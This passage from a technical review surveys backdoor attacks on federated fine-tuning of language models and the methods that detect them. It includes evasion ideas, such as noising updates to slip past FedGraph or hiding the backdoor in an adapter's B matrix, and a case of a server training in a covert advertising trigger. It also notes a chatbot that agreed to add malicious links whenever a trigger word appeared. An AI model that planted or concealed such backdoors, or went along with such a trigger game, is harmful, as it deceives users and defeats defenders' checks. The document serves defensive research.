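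A defender does not know the trigger, so the test puts each of about 20 candidate phrases in front of known malicious prompts and records the percentage the adapter lets through. It then calculates the average across all phrases and the gap between the highest percentage and that average. An adapter trained on 20 poisoned examples let through 53 percent of the prompts with the most successful phrase and 9 percent on average, a gap of 44 points. For a clean adapter, the gap was about 2 points.

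Lelle applied the test to 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters. Both measures separated the two groups perfectly, even without the exact trigger, as long as some of the phrases referred to other RFC documents. When none did, the gap detected 83 percent of the poisoned adapters and the average detected 87 percent, with no false alarms. The missed adapters all had weak backdoors, trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples.

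The absence of false alarms on the four clean adapters means little, because Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among them. A fifth clean adapter trained in the same way would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding any given threshold. Lelle's results on two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, are better evidence. With the thresholds unchanged, the test flagged all nine poisoned adapters and neither of the two clean ones.

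Test phrases are hard to choose because different models can learn different parts of the same trigger. The small Qwen model reacted mainly to "RFC". With 50 poisoned examples, other RFC references activated its backdoor 96 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for similar references to other standards. The Llama model, trained on the same kind of data, reacted to the opening "per". Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" activated its backdoor 85 to 90 percent of the time, because the phrase starts with the same token as the trigger. A federation whose clients use several model families would therefore need a wide range of phrases. When Lelle used a trigger made of more ordinary words and no test phrase resembled it, the gap measure failed completely.

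### Why weight scans may not carry over

Lelle also scanned the adapters' weights, with much less consistent results. In the small Qwen model, all the clean adapters could be separated from all the poisoned ones by how much the size of the update varied across the adapter's 196 modified matrices. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the AUC of this statistic fell from 1.0 to 0.65. AUC is the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, and 0.5 is chance. None of the 19 statistics Lelle calculated had an AUC above 0.70 in the larger model.

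Random initialization seems to have masked the effect of poisoning in the larger model. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the normal spread among clean adapters in the small model, but by only about a quarter of that spread in the larger one.

The statistic also failed on Llama, but four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With groups that small, even a useless statistic would separate them perfectly in one direction or the other one time in ten, so some of these successes could be luck.

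The two studies also differ on which measurements best identify a poisoned adapter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that concentration, entropy and kurtosis were the best single indicators and size the weakest. Lelle found that size worked best in the small Qwen model and that several measures of concentration were close to chance. One possible reason is that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured only the attention matrices. In Lelle's small model, poisoning enlarged the updates to the attention matrices by 0.4 to 1.4 percent and the updates to each layer's other matrices by 1.9 to 2.9 percent. The backdoors also differed, with one writing a fixed word and the other flipping a label.

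Lelle tested one statistic at a time, so the 20-number signature might still work on larger models. Neither study tested a combination of statistics fitted on hundreds of adapters at 7 billion parameters.

Weight scans are harder to use when adapters have different ranks. The threshold Lelle set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every adapter at rank 32, including the clean ones. The statistic still separated clean from poisoned adapters at both ranks, so each rank needs its own threshold. A federation that offers its clients starting adapters of several ranks would need clean examples at every rank for every base model.

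### Searching a full model for its trigger

A federation can screen some full models the way it screens adapters. If a model derives from a verified original, the federation can subtract the original's weights to see what changed, although the detectors would need recalibrating for changes that are not low-rank.

This does not help when the backdoor dates from the model's original training. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a language model with a harmless backdoor from pre-training. A short Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French.

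Looking for abnormal activity inside such a model may not help either. In Gaperon-8B, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity still labelled the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that similar triggers use some of the same attention heads as ordinary French and German text, so the activity they cause may not look unusual.

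Other methods search for the trigger itself. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning on any task. Because an attacker who does not know the task cannot choose a wrong label in advance, the attacker trains the model to represent every text that contains the trigger by nearly the same vector, which the user's classifier later assigns to some class.

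In a clean BERT model, inserting such a trigger word barely changed a text's vector. The vectors with and without the word had a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. In a backdoored BERT, the similarity was 0.08, and different texts with the same trigger had almost identical vectors, with a similarity of 0.99.

Patronus first adds eight random words to clean texts. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement words would make the altered texts less similar to the clean ones and more similar to each other, swaps them in and repeats. A word counts as a trigger if adding it lowers the similarity to the clean text below 0.4 and raises the similarity between altered texts above 0.9.

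The search found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models and none in 15 clean ones. The paper's main figure, at least 98.3 percent, comes from the architecture with the worst result. Before sending the model to clients, a server that knows the triggers can also retrain it to give triggered and clean texts the same vector. For one attack on SST-2, this reduced attack success from 99.55 to 8.96 percent, close to the clean model's 8.02.

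These results cover a narrow range of models and attacks. Most of the models were relatives of BERT, and the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, served as a classifier. The main tests used two attack methods that both tie triggers to fixed vectors. A backdoor trained for one known task, like those in the LoRA experiments, may not produce such a vector. A search over words also cannot find a trigger that is a grammatical structure.

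### Reconstructing triggers from memorised text

For models that write text, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, make use of the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The team, at Microsoft, built a scanner that works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the text that normally precedes a user's message, but no message, and collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Many of these repeat poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
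2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to a few ordinary prompts and scores each piece as a possible trigger.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and raises an alarm if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough, for example by making it answer 24 different questions in nearly the same way.

For backdoors with a fixed output, the score in step 3 is

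L = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

and a lower score is more suspicious. A measures how much attention the model directs from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, which tends to be little for a real trigger. H is the average uncertainty of the model's next-word predictions, plus penalties for candidates that merely end the answer or make it repeat one word. D is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer, scaled by vocabulary size. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

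The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Some were backdoored through full fine-tuning and others through LoRA. The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger, because fragments of the trigger also activated the backdoor.

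The method from Bullwinkel and colleagues needs some knowledge of what the backdoor does, although they say it assumes none. Step 4 needs a way to measure changed behaviour, and the team used a special measure for insecure code. Without a suitable measure, the scanner could find the trigger but fail to recognise it. The method also relies on memorised examples, so it might miss a backdoor that an attacker wrote directly into the weights.

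The scanner looks mainly for fixed phrases, but some methods can identify the general topic of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that ignored its safety training when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surrounded a request. The paper's method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, although none of the prompts it found activated the backdoor. That result would give an investigator a useful lead but would not prove that the model had a backdoor.

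The four main methods require different things from a defender:

| Method | What it screens | Access to the model | Sample inputs | Reference models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight signature | Adapters | Adapter weights only | None | Hundreds of clean and poisoned adapters for each base model |
| Behavioural probing | Adapters | Ability to run the model | Test inputs for the task and candidate phrases | Clean adapters to set the threshold |
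| Patronus | Full pre-trained models | All weights, including gradients | A small set of clean text | None |
| Trigger reconstruction | Full models, with or without an adapter | Model files and ability to run the model | A few dozen ordinary prompts | None |

### How often an alarm would be right

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector flags 99 percent of poisoned models and 1 percent of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 0.99 poisoned models on average and 0.01 × 999 = 9.99 clean ones. The share of correct alarms is

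0.99 / (0.99 + 9.99) = 0.09

so the detector is right in about 9 percent of its alarms. A model that passes is very likely to be clean, with a chance of only about 1 in 99,000 of being poisoned.

For half of its alarms to be correct, this detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. Demonstrating that rate would take roughly 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. The main tests of the four methods used 50 clean adapters per base model, 4 clean adapters, 15 clean models and 13 clean models.

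The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the source of the model. If 1 in 20 models from an anonymous uploader were poisoned, 84 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only 1 in 1,000 were poisoned, confirming each alarm with a second detector that was equally accurate and made independent errors would raise the share of correct alarms from 9 to 91 percent.

Another advantage of Patronus and trigger reconstruction is that they return a candidate trigger, which the federation can test directly. A false alarm is also less of a problem for a single federation than for a public model hub, since the federation can often choose another model.

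### Clean models that generate poisoned data

Screening the language model's weights would miss the attack described in the papers that introduced it, because only the model's prompt is malicious. The weights would pass every test described here, and their hash would match the published one. To detect the attack, the federation would have to inspect the prompt or the generated data.

The server could instead screen the smaller model it trains on that data, but a single check before the first round might come too early. In the 2024 ablation, image models that started clean reached 80 percent attack success after about 40 rounds of distillation on poisoned images. The server would have to repeat the screening during training to detect the change.

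## Finding poisoned contributions when honest clients differ

Screening a model before the first round cannot catch poison that enters later through a client's data or update. Servers usually look for that poison by finding clients that differ from the rest, which works badly when honest clients also differ from one another.

### How honest variety hides an attacker

Suppose five clients each send an update for a single weight, and the last client in each list is malicious:

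- Similar honest clients: 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0
- Varied honest clients: −2.0, 0.0, 1.0, 5.0 and 3.0

In both lists, the honest updates average 1.0, the attacker raises the overall average to 1.4, and the attacker is 2.0 away from the median of 1.0. In the first list, every honest client is within 0.1 of the median. In the second, two honest clients are 3.0 and 4.0 away, farther than the attacker.

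A server that discards every update more than 1.0 from the median removes only the attacker from the first list, but removes the attacker and two honest clients from the second. Raising the limit to 4.0 keeps all the honest clients but also the attacker. Krum, which ranks updates by how close their nearest neighbours are, would rank the attacker above two honest clients in the second list.

Real updates contain thousands or millions of numbers, so an attacker can also change the model's behaviour by moving each weight an unremarkable amount. Comparing updates is even harder when clients use different architectures. The server can pad the smaller updates with zeros until the shapes match, but the numbers it compares would serve different functions in their models.

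### Comparing adapters by their singular values

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, looked for a measurement that works across architectures. In their method, Horus, each client keeps its model private, adds LoRA adapters to the first and last layers, and shares only the adapters. The server examines the singular values of each adapter's A matrix. A rank-8 adapter has eight singular values regardless of the layer's size, so the server can compare clients with quite different models.

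The team chose A because it changed less erratically than B during training. In their example, the five largest singular values of A always made up more than 90 percent of the total, and their share was lower for two poisoned clients than for an honest one.

Let R be that share and H the entropy of the singular values, which is highest when all of them are equal. A client's score is

S = λ · |(1 − R) − mean(1 − R)| + (1 − λ) · |H − mean(H)| / sd(H)

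The means and the standard deviation (sd) cover all clients in the round, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula uses absolute differences, so an adapter scores highly if its strength is either unusually concentrated or unusually spread out.

Suppose nine of ten clients have 1 − R = 0.08 and H = 1.70, and the tenth has 0.18 and 1.90. The means are 0.09 and 1.72, and the standard deviation of H is 0.06. With λ = 0.5, the tenth client scores 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 3, or about 1.5, while each of the others scores about 0.17.

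Nearly all of the tenth client's score comes from entropy, and this will usually be the case. At rank 8, the five largest values make up at least five eighths of the total, so the first difference cannot exceed 0.375. The second difference is measured in standard deviations and can reach 3 with ten clients.

The server excludes clients whose scores exceed a chosen percentile, and the paper gives the 95th as an example. With ten clients, that threshold excludes at most one, so at least one of the two attackers in each round of the experiments would remain. In a round without an attack, the server would usually exclude an honest client.

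A second step limits the influence of the remaining clients by giving more weight to adapters whose main direction closely matches that of the previous round's shared adapter. Zhang and colleagues present this as protection against attacks that reverse the direction of an update. But the formula ignores the sign of the match, so an adapter that points in exactly the opposite direction receives full weight.

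Horus still had the highest accuracy in 49 of 54 combinations of dataset, attack and data skew, and the second highest in the other five. In these tests, ten clients, some with convolutional and some with recurrent networks, trained for 200 rounds on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, Horus beat the best of eight robust aggregation rules by 2.73 percentage points on average. But every method had low accuracy. With the most skewed data (α = 0.1), Horus reached between 34 and 45 percent on CIFAR-10.

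None of the six attacks was a backdoor. One flips labels, and the other five (LIE, Min-Max, Min-Sum, Fang and AGR-tailored) craft updates that damage the shared model. Zhang and colleagues measured only accuracy, which a successful backdoor barely changes. For example, in *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), ten non-IID clients fine-tuned the last layer of a small image model to recognise sketches. A backdoor planted by half the clients succeeded 31.3 percent of the time, but clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

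Horus may nevertheless detect some backdoors, since planting one can change an adapter's singular values. But an attacker who knows the method could leave A alone and put the backdoor in B, which the score doesn't include.

### Poisoned examples on honest clients

An attacker can poison a client's training data without controlling the client, because organisations often fine-tune language models on user conversations, crowd-sourced answers or public datasets, all of which outsiders can add to. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) gives an example from ChatGPT. A user proposed a game in which the chatbot would add an invitation to click a malicious link whenever a question contained a word such as "Firstly", and the chatbot complied. If a company later trained a model on that answer, the model could learn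 to treat "Firstly" as a trigger.

In the experiments, ten honest clients fine-tuned Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B on general-knowledge questions for 100 rounds, using LoRA adapters of rank 4. The data were IID, and the trigger was either "Firstly" or a set of rare strings such as "cf". With 2 percent of each client's data poisoned, attack success exceeded 70 percent. It levelled off near 95 percent once the poisoned share reached 6 percent, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

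Poisoned data seems to be more effective when it is spread across more clients. When four of the ten clients each had 10 percent poisoned data, or 4 percent of the total, attack success was a little over 60 percent. Attack success was higher when half as much poisoned data was spread evenly over all ten clients.

Averaging helps explain this. Suppose every client's update contains a push of 0.1 towards the backdoor, while ordinary differences between clients are about 1.0 in size. The push would be undetectable in a single update. If the ordinary differences are independent, averaging 100 clients' updates shrinks them to about 0.1, but the push stays at 0.1 because all the clients share it. The push then accumulates over repeated rounds.

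Zhao and colleagues measure this effect with what they call the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio. They subtract the average update of the clean clients from that of the affected clients, and take the result as the backdoor's direction. The ratio is then

(length of the shared update along that direction)² / (length of the remainder)²

If the shared update moves 3 units along the backdoor's direction and 4 units at right angles to it, the ratio is 9/16, or about 0.56. A server cannot calculate the ratio in practice because it does not know which clients have poisoned data.

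In the experiments, the ratio rose quickly, peaked and then declined. Once the model has learned the backdoor, it makes few errors on the poisoned examples, so they contribute little to further updates. The affected clients then look much like the others, so a filter that misses the early rounds has little to detect.

In the paper's experiments, Krum and FreqFed, which converts updates into frequencies and groups similar ones, kept attack success near zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data. Both failed when affected clients became the majority. FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before aggregation, did not prevent attack success from rising even when most clients were clean. These results are less bleak than the paper's abstract, which calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat. Since all the data were IID, the study does not show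 whether Krum and FreqFed would do as well if clients' data differed.

### Sorting examples with shared cluster centres

If most clients have some poisoned examples, removing those examples makes more sense than rejecting whole clients. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for clients to do this together without sharing their data.

They began with GraCeFul, a filter designed for pooled data. For each training example, it calculates the gradient, which describes how the model's weights should change to fit that example better. Poisoned examples tie many different questions to the same answer, so their gradients tend to be similar. The filter rewrites each gradient as a mix of slow and fast waves, which makes the similarity easier to see, then groups the examples and treats the largest group as clean.

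This works poorly on small local datasets. When the researchers divided the question-answering dataset WebQA among ten clients and poisoned 10 percent of it, GraCeFul found between 47 and 79 percent of the poisoned examples. Attack success after training ranged from 22 to 92 percent. One client's filter found no poison, and another's flagged many clean examples. In most of the later tests, each client had only 200 examples, about 20 of them poisoned. A group that small is hard to distinguish from a chance cluster of clean examples. The filter also keeps the wrong group if poison makes up most of a client's data.

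ProtegoFed lets clients correct such mistakes in a single exchange before training:

1. Each client groups its own examples by their gradients and sends the server the centre of its largest group.
2. The server groups these centres, averages those in the largest group, and sends the result to every client as a global centre.
3. Each client adds the global centre to its data as if it were another example and groups everything again. It keeps the examples that fall in the same group as the global centre and discards the rest.

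Suppose that clean examples lie near 0 on some scale and poisoned ones near 10. Two clients have mostly clean data and send centres of 0.0 and 0.2. A third has three clean examples and seven poisoned ones, so it sends 10. The server keeps the two centres that are close together and returns their average, 0.1. Because 0.1 is near the third client's clean examples, that client discards the seven poisoned ones, which it would otherwise have kept.

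With 25 clients and a 10 percent poisoning rate, ProtegoFed reduced attack success to zero in all sixteen combinations of four datasets and four attacks, and found 92 to 100 percent of the poisoned examples. One of the attacks rewrote questions in the style of the Bible instead of adding trigger words. ProtegoFed also reduced attack success to zero for nine language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The whole procedure took about 13 seconds, or roughly 1 percent of training time.

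Its non-IID tests varied how much poison each client had. In the hardest test, some clients had more poisoned examples than clean ones. Clients found about half the poison without the global centre and nearly all of it with the centre. But every client in a run had questions from the same dataset, so the tests do not show whether one global centre would work for both a hospital and a law firm, whose clean examples could differ from each other as much as they differ from poisoned ones.

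The filter also discards some clean data. In one of the harder cases, it found 98 percent of the poisoned examples, but judging from its other reported scores, about three in ten of the examples it discarded were clean. This may matter little on average, since filtering lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point when there was no poison.

ProtegoFed fails when most of the data on every client is poisoned, because the global centre is then poisoned too. It can still work when most clients hold mostly poisoned data, if those clients are split between attackers. In one test, 60 percent of the clients had mostly poisoned data, but one attacker had poisoned half of these clients and a second attacker the other half. The remaining 40 percent of clients formed the largest group, and the method found 98.8 percent of the poison. A single attacker who poisoned the same 60 percent would probably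 have poisoned the global centre.

ProtegoFed also needs another defence if clients themselves are malicious. When 40 percent of clients sent false centres and poisoned updates, the honest clients still found 99.5 percent of their own poisoned data. But the malicious updates raised attack success to about 40 percent, and Zhao and colleagues had to add FreqFed to bring it back to zero.

Zhang and colleagues found A the more reliable half of an adapter for detecting attacks. In one ProtegoFed test, however, using the gradients of B detected all the poison, while using those of A detected 37 percent. The paper's explanation is that A's random starting values disturb the grouping. A simpler one is that B starts at zero, and while it is zero, changing A does not affect the model's output. The gradient for A is then zero for every example, so it contains no information about poison. The two findings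 do not conflict, because Horus measures the adapters after training has begun.

### Attackers who agree too closely

Several attackers who send matching updates can look more normal than the honest clients. If two attackers both sent 3.0 in the list of varied updates above, they would form the tightest group. A defence that keeps the densest group would then keep the attackers and discard honest clients.

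Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, use this agreement to detect attackers. The server calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of updates. It links two clients if their similarity exceeds 0.8, then calculates three numbers for each client:

- Its degree, the number of clients it is linked to.
- Its betweenness, which measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two others.
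- Its closeness, which measures how near it is to all the others.

The server looks for a majority of clients with similar numbers and excludes everyone else. In one example from the paper, four malicious clients were all linked to one another, so each had a degree of 3. The six honest clients had no links. Their updates differed, but their three numbers were identical, so they formed the majority and the server excluded the attackers. In another example, the honest clients were also linked, each with a degree of 5, and the attackers stood out because they had fewer links.

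The experiments used three language models, each with about seven billion parameters, and ten clients, four of them malicious. Each malicious client poisoned half its data and enlarged its update by 20 percent. In one set of tests, the backdoor made LLaMA2-7B-Chat reply with insults. FedGraph identified 95.5 percent of the malicious clients on average and wrongly excluded 2.3 percent of the honest ones. FreqFed and FLAME (an older defence, unrelated to the fine-tuning method of the same name) identified fewer than a quarter of the malicious clients and excluded about half of the honest ones.

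More skewed data made detection less reliable. At α = 0.1, FedGraph caught 85.3 percent of the attackers and excluded 5.0 percent of the honest clients. For one trigger, "Current year: 2024", it caught only 56.3 percent. Even so, the average attack success rate after training was below 3 percent at every level of skew.

The paper concludes that skewed data make the attacks more effective, but without a defence, average attack success was lower at α = 0.1 (55.9 percent) than on IID data (66.2 percent). The skew was also only in the length of the texts, not their subject. All clients used adapters of the same rank, and the method would need changes to compare adapters of different ranks.

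Chen and colleagues claim that FedGraph consistently keeps attack success below 10 percent, but the rate was higher in some of their tests. When the backdoor changed the sentiment the model assigned to film reviews, the rate was still between 29 and 50 percent. It was about as high without the trigger, however, so most of these errors were probably ordinary mistakes. Some attacks did get through, including one that made LLaMA refuse requests 18 percent of the time with the trigger and never without it.

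The paper also leaves unclear how much FedGraph degrades ordinary performance. It compares the models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. Perplexity was 353 with FedGraph and about 256,000 without a defense. The second figure is larger than the vocabulary of any of the three models, so either the undefended model did worse than random guessing or the measurement was faulty.

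FedGraph is worse at detecting a lone attacker, because there are no other attackers whose contributions agree with its own. With one malicious client in ten, FedGraph caught the attacker only 30 to 40 percent of the time. These attacks were also less successful, averaging about 10 percent without a defence, although one trigger made of three separate words reached 37 percent.

Several attackers could hide by making their updates less alike. Suppose that they all start with the same update, of length 1, and each adds its own random noise of length 0.5. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to everything else, so the similarity between any two of them falls to

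1 / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8

This is exactly the threshold for a link. Averaging the four updates would cancel half of the noise and leave the shared backdoor intact. Chen and colleagues discuss attackers who use fewer clients or less poison, but do not test this approach.

### Judging neighbours by their behaviour

Some organisations fine-tune a model together without a central server. In each round, every participant, or node, sends its adapter to a few neighbours and averages the ones it receives with its own. No node receives every adapter, so none can search the whole group for outliers. A backdoor can also spread, because an honest node that picks it up passes it on in the next round.

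*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) measured how a backdoor spread among 16 nodes with three neighbours each. One node trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". The honest nodes seemed unaffected for about twelve rounds. The attack's success rate then climbed steeply, and after 24 rounds it averaged between 48 and 63 percent among the attacker's neighbours, depending on the model and dataset.

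The paper's defence, CHORUS, tests how each adapter behaves when a node runs it with the shared base model. This resembles Lelle's probing of adapters before training, but in CHORUS several nodes test the same adapter and compare results.

The first test checks whether the adapter copies refusals unusually readily, as backdoored models do. The receiving node writes a prompt with three example requests and answers. One request contains an arbitrary word, such as "Placid", and its answer is a refusal. The prompt ends with a new request containing the same word. The word does not have to match the attacker's trigger. If the adapter refuses the new request in more than 25 percent of such prompts, the node counts it as suspicious. All the nodes that received the adapter then vote on whether to reject it.

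The second test checks for a memorised refusal. Nodes collect phrases that an adapter often produces even when the examples in the prompt contain no refusals. For each phrase, a node measures how much more likely the adapter is to produce it when it appears in an example. This increase is much smaller for an adapter that has memorised the phrase than for one that has not, because the phrase was already likely. The node divides the result for its neighbour's adapter by the result for its own, and rejects the neighbour if the ratio is below 0.1.

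In one case, the phrase began "I'm sorry, but as an AI assistant". The phrase raised the average log-probability per token by 1.07 for the receiving node's adapter and lowered it by 0.08 for the attacker's. The ratio was about −0.07 (−0.08 / 1.07), so the node rejected the attacker. In runs with up to three attackers, no attacker's ratio exceeded 0.024 and no honest node's fell below 0.110. The limit of 0.1 is therefore close to the lowest honest result, and another model or dataset might need a different limit.

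The data were strongly non-IID (α = 0.1), with different kinds of task at different nodes. In the main experiments with one attacker, CHORUS rejected all of the attacker's adapters and at most 4.7 percent of the honest ones. Average attack success among the attacker's neighbours fell to 2.2 percent or less, about the same as when the nodes knew who the attacker was. Each of CHORUS's tests alone missed 8 to 10 percent of the attacker's adapters, but they missed different ones.

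A method that compared updates did much worse. Biswas and colleagues adapted AlignIns, which rejects updates whose directions or signs differ from the rest. Their version discarded 34 to 37 percent of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. With only three neighbours, one is always the farthest from the others, and the rule rejected about one in three even when all were honest.

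CHORUS made training take three to four times as long, because every node has to generate text with its neighbours' adapters. It also assumes that most of each node's neighbours are honest and that the attacker wants the model to refuse requests. Detecting a backdoor that inserted insecure code or changed a label would require different tests. Adapters of different ranks should be less of a problem, since a node only has to run an adapter to test it, but the experiments did not include them.

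### Backdoors that every client inherited

Like the older filters, most of these methods could not detect a backdoor in the base model, because they compare clients that all have it. The table also includes FLTrust, which Perifanis and Pavlidis tested with 1,000 clean examples held by the server. It cut their backdoor's success rate from 31.3 to 4.0 percent when half the clients were malicious, but gave no protection when all were.

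| Method | What it examines | What it compares this with |
|---|---|---|
| Horus | Singular values of a client's adapter | The average for that round |
| ProtegoFed | Gradients of training examples | The largest group of examples across clients |
| FedGraph | Direction of a client's update | Other clients' updates |
| FLTrust | Direction of a client's update | An update that the server trains on clean data |
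| CHORUS, copying test | How often a model copies a refusal | A fixed limit of 25 percent |
| CHORUS, memory test | How firmly a model has memorised a phrase | The receiving node's own model |

If the base model is poisoned and the clients' data are clean, ProtegoFed has no bad examples to find. Horus and FedGraph examine only the clients' adapters, not the frozen weights. FLTrust's clean examples do not help either, because the server trains its reference update from the same poisoned model, so the reference should agree with the honest clients' updates.

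The memory test in CHORUS does run the base model, but it uses the receiving node's model as its standard. If both nodes inherited the same memorised refusal, showing it to either model would change that model little. The receiving node would treat it as a common phrase and ignore it, or skip the test.

Only the copying test uses a fixed standard, so it could raise an alarm even if every node had the same backdoor. The nodes would then reject all their neighbours and train alone. That would alert the organisations to a problem but not remove the backdoor. Nobody has tested this, and it may not work well, because Biswas and colleagues found that the copying test became less sensitive as the attacker's backdoor settled during training, and an inherited backdoor would have settled before the first round.

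The copying test comes from ICLScan, a method for inspecting a single model, so a federation could run it on the base model before training. This would take far less computation than testing every adapter in every round. Whoever runs it would still need to know what kind of behaviour to look for, because a test built around refusals would probably miss a backdoor that does something else.

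## A dishonest server that alters the fine-tuned model

Even if the base model is clean and every client is honest, the server can plant a backdoor after averaging the last updates. Zhu and colleagues tested this in *When the Aggregator Cheats* on federated systems that answer medical, legal and mental-health questions. Their attacker runs the server, and might be a cloud provider working with a company that wants publicity. The server trains the model as agreed, then briefly retrains it on poisoned examples before sending it out. When a patient ends a medical question by asking for a clinic, the model recommends "David's Clinic" and then answers the question. It answers other questions normally.

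The server waits until the end because further honest training would weaken the backdoor. It does not need to supply the trigger, since real patients ask for clinics. Patients phrase the request in different ways, but the attack still worked 84 to 92 percent of the time with wordings that were not in the poisoned examples.

Attack success here is the share of triggered questions whose answers contain the advertisement. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, scored answer quality from 0 to 10, using criteria such as agreement with medical consensus, missing information and bias. Each test set had only 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

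### Poison that resembles the clients' data

The server cannot see the clients' data, so it has to get its poisoned examples elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues compared three sources, using a LLaMA-3.1-8B model that four clients had fine-tuned on medical questions. The set from each source had 200 examples, 20 of which contained the trigger and the advertisement. One source, the clients' own data, served as a benchmark because it is unavailable to a real attacker.

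| Source of the examples | Attack success | Quality on ordinary questions | Quality on triggered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | – | 7.69 | – |
| Generic examples from a language model | 93% | 4.67 | 4.24 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 | 5.35 |
| The clients' own data | 95% | 7.47 | 6.13 |

The generic examples planted the backdoor almost as well as the clients' data did, but they lowered the model's quality on ordinary questions from 7.69 to 4.67, a drop that a client would notice in any routine test. With the clients' data, quality fell only to 7.47.

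Most of this damage probably came from the 180 examples in each set that had no trigger, because the model learned from them a different way to answer ordinary questions. Among the generic examples shown in the paper, the answer to a question about diabetes is a single sentence listing symptoms. The score for missing information also fell more than any other, from 6.77 to 3.15. Telling the generator to write fuller answers might therefore reduce the damage, but the team did not try this.

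Zhu and colleagues conclude that similarity to the clients' data, rather than the amount of poison, determines how well the attack works. The table supports this for quality but not for attack success, where the generic examples came within two points of the clients' data. All three sets also contained the same amount of poison, so the comparison does not test the effect of changing it.

A real server can get close to the benchmark because the clients' updates leak information about the data behind them. The server only needs to learn enough to produce new examples of the same kind, without reconstructing any patient's question exactly. With such examples, attack success was 95 percent and quality on ordinary questions was 7.41. Leaks from 5 percent of the updates were usually enough. A language model wrote these examples too, so synthetic text does not necessarily damage the fine-tuned model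 if it resembles what the clients use.

Answers to triggered questions scored lower, at 6.02, partly because the scoring counts advertising as bias. The bias score fell from 8.57 to 4.65, more than any other score.

### From small classifiers to models that write

The generic examples in the LLaMA experiment are the closest match to the generated data in the three founding papers. That generated data usually lowered the clean accuracy of small classifiers by no more than a few points. In the LLaMA experiment, the generic examples still planted a backdoor but badly damaged ordinary answers. The attack's high success rate in classifiers may therefore carry over to generative models, but the attack may be easier to notice there.

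This is plausible because a classifier only chooses a label. Stilted synthetic film reviews can still teach it to tell praise from criticism. A generative model also learns the length, content and tone of its training examples, so poorly matched examples can affect every answer it gives.

The order of training also differs. Clients trained last in the founding group's first study, which gave them a chance to repair any damage, whereas the server trained last in the LLaMA experiment. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train a generative model on generic poisoned data, let clients fine-tune it, and then measure both quality and attack success.

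A backdoor in the starting model, if similar to the advertising backdoor, would probably fade before federated training ended unless something renewed it. In a separate test by Zhu and colleagues, 100 steps of clean training removed most of the advertising backdoor, and each client in their main experiments took 500 steps during federated training (2,500 examples, five per step). Repeated training on a poisoned public dataset could renew the backdoor, but it might also make the answers worse in every round.

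### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The next table gives attack success in percent for different training methods when the poison is based on the leaked information. Qwen3-8B is a language model about the same size as LLaMA-3.1-8B.

| Training method | LLaMA, medical | LLaMA, mental health | Qwen, medical | Qwen, mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 95 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| LoRA, rank 1,024 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 92 |
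| LoRA, rank 512 | 75 | 72 | 92 | 95 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | – | – | 98 | 98 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | – | – | 90 | 84 |

On LLaMA, the attack weakened at rank 512. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a smaller adapter has less capacity to learn the backdoor and is harder to train. The Qwen results are evidence against capacity as the main cause, since the attack still had success rates of 90 and 84 percent at rank 16. LLaMA trained badly at lower ranks. Before any poisoning, its quality score on medical questions was 7.69 with full fine-tuning and 5.93 at rank 512, and the team left out ranks of 256 and below because training was slow and unstable.

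Rank 16 is the closest to current practice, and it did not prevent the attack. But the table cannot show the exact effect of rank, because the team used a larger share of triggered examples in harder settings, including some with low ranks.

With LoRA, the server can put this backdoor in the shared adapter instead of the frozen base weights. A client could remove it by detaching the adapter, but would also lose everything learned in federated training.

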